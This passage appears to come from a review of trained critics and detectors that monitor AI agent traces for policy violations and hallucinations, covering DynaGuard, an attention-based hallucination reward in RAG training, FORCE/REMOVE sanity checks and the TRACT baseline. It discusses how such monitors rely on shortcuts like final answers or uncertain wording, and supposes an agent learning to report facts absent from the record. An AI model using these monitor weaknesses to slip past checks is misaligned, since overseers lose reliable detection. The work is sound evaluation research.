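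These results come from 25 violating and 25 compliant runs. A critic that found 20 of the 25 violations would have a recall of 80%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 91%. If another critic found 15, the 20-point gap between them would have a margin of error of about 25 points, assuming their misses were unrelated. The true value of the AUC, measured at 0.87, could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.77 to 0.97. The test is good evidence of a large failure but is too small to rank two reasonably good critics.

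The comparison also favours whitening because the team generated calibration examples for the airline rules, while DynaGuard-8B had none. A fairer test would let DynaGuard-8B's developers use those examples too, at least to set a threshold.

Part of the weakness may lie in how DynaGuard gives its verdict. On DynaBench, Rachmil and colleagues applied whitening to DynaGuard-8B's activations, which raised its F1 from 73.1% to 80.6%. The model apparently represents more about compliance than its written verdict shows. The same method reached 78.4% on Qwen3-8B without DynaGuard's extra training, so that training added only about two points.

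### From general truthfulness to the evidence at hand

A critic trained to recognise false statements might not transfer to hallucination in the narrower sense of claims that the evidence doesn't support. For example, "Refunds start at 3 hours" may be true of most airlines but contradict the rulebook in this case.

*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (Jia, Chang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small critic on true and false answers to TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. The critic's input is the size of the outputs of the model's attention heads, and its output is a risk H between 0 and 1. Its AUC was 0.76 on held-out pairs from TruthfulQA.

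They then froze the critic and used it on a different task, answering questions from supplied passages. Three agents plan the query, choose the passages and write the answer, and all of them train on the reward

R = F1 − 0.08 H

where F1 measures how closely the answer matches a reference. On RAGTruth, a set of questions with supporting passages, 21.2% of the resulting answers from Qwen3-8B contained unsupported claims, according to GPT-4o-mini. The best rival system had 32.0%. With two other base models, the gap was 5.6 and 3.3 points.

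The rival is a separate system, so the critic may not be responsible for the whole difference. Jia and colleagues did train their own system without the critic, but they report the quality of its answers and not its rate of unsupported claims. They also ran a useful control, in which they shuffled the critic's scores among the answers so that the penalties had the same sizes but landed at random:

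| Penalty used in training | Relevant words recovered | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 36.0% | 44.4% |
| The critic's scores, shuffled | 38.2% | 37.5% | 46.2% |
| The critic's scores | 48.1% | 38.2% | 47.9% |

The real scores gave the best results on all three measures, so they seem to contain some information about the new task. But random penalties produced about half of the improvement in F1, which suggests that part of the gain does not come from detecting hallucinations.

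A more direct test would measure how many unsupported claims the TruthfulQA critic detects in answers based on passages. Jia and colleagues report an AUC of 0.74 on RAGTruth, but for a different critic trained on RAGTruth's own labels. That result shows that the internal signals are informative about evidence, but not that a critic trained on general truthfulness can use them.

One of the paper's examples points to a likely problem. A question asks why a grand duke's wife died, and the selected passages don't give a cause. The system answers "not mentioned", and the critic assigns a high risk. Jia and colleagues count this as a success because the reference answer is "stroke". But the system's answer accurately describes the passages, so it isn't a hallucination. An airline agent trained with such a critic could learn to report a delay even when the record doesn't show one.

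### Checking that a detector uses the reasoning

A detector can also appear to generalise because it relies on something that is present in every domain, such as the final answer. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, propose two edits that reveal this:

- FORCE replaces the final answer with the correct one, in a standard format.
- REMOVE deletes the steps that announce the answer.

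Both leave the rest of the trace unchanged. If a detector evaluates the reasoning, it should separate good traces from bad ones about as well after the edit as before.

The team applied these checks to eight detectors, using traces from five models on four benchmarks in mathematics, graduate-level science, causal reasoning and tracking swapped objects. Several detectors gave very different results after the edits, so they had depended heavily on the answers. Most of them work by measuring how much ten traces for the same question disagree. None is a trained critic that scores a single trace, so the result doesn't show that such critics have the same weakness. The edits need few resources, so any developer could try them.

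A fall in accuracy doesn't always mean the critic is at fault, however. Suppose the airline agent reports the delay and cites the 3-hour rule correctly, but then wrongly announces that a refund is due. FORCE would replace that announcement, which is the only wrong statement in the trace, so a good critic should change its score. Developers can make the checks more informative by using step labels to choose traces whose errors come earlier.

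Zollicoffer and colleagues also built TRACT, a detector that measures simple features of the text, such as question marks, growing use of words that express doubt, uneven step lengths and how many words the ten traces share. It remained stable in more settings than the other detectors and was competitive with them on unedited traces.

TRACT doesn't check any claim. The sentence "the flight was 4 hours late" contains no sign of hesitation, so if all ten traces repeated it, TRACT would be unlikely to flag it. TRACT is therefore a good baseline for a trained hallucination critic. If the critic can't beat a count of question marks and words that express doubt in a new domain, it may have learned little more than the style of uncertain writing.

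Even these simple features change meaning between kinds of text. A trace that questions itself may be confused if its steps are short, but may be explaining carefully if it is written in full paragraphs. TRACT therefore gives less weight to such features when the average step length w is close to 28 words. It multiplies them by 1 − α, where

α = exp( −(w − 28)² / 100 )

The features keep about 86% of their weight at 14 words and have no weight at 28. A trained critic has no such explicit adjustment, so a developer should test it on both terse and wordy traces.

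### Do specialised critics generalise worse than general ones?

None of these studies trains a specialised and a general critic on the same traces and tests both on new material, so they can't settle the question. Instead, they compare trained critics with prompted judges, which are often much larger and were trained on far more varied text. DynaGuard-8B's poor results on airline rules are evidence that training on one set of policies doesn't guarantee transfer to another, but they don't show whether a general critic trained on the same dialogues would have done better.

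A specialist critic could generalise better or worse than a general one. It is trained on fewer kinds of error, so training may not correct a shortcut that works for most of its examples. A general critic trained on the same traces must also detect other errors, for which the shortcut fails. But a specialist that is given only the rulebook and the relevant facts has fewer irrelevant features to learn from.

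How a critic receives its rules may matter more than how specialised it is. A policy critic that learned the 3-hour limit in training will apply the wrong limit once the airline changes it. One that reads the current rule alongside the trace at least has the information it needs. AdaGuard, which reads a written policy with each message, did well on policy categories absent from its training, whereas ToolCritic's developers tested it only with familiar tools. Those critics score messages and tool calls, so neither result establishes whether the same is true for critics of reasoning traces.

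Changing the evidence but not the trace, which can stop a critic from learning the style of inserted errors, also works as a test of this. Take a trace that correctly reports a delay of 2 hours 10 minutes and then issues a refund:

| Aspect | Change | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | Lower the refund limit from 3 hours to 2 | The violation disappears |
| Hallucination | Change the delay in the flight record to 1 hour 20 minutes | The reported delay becomes a hallucination |
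| Coverage | Add a request for a meal voucher to the customer's message | The coverage score falls |

Giving the original and changed versions to a specialised critic and a general critic trained on the same data would show which critic depends more on its training rules. Of the three tests, the coverage test is needed most, because none of these studies measures whether a critic can still find omissions when the requests are new.
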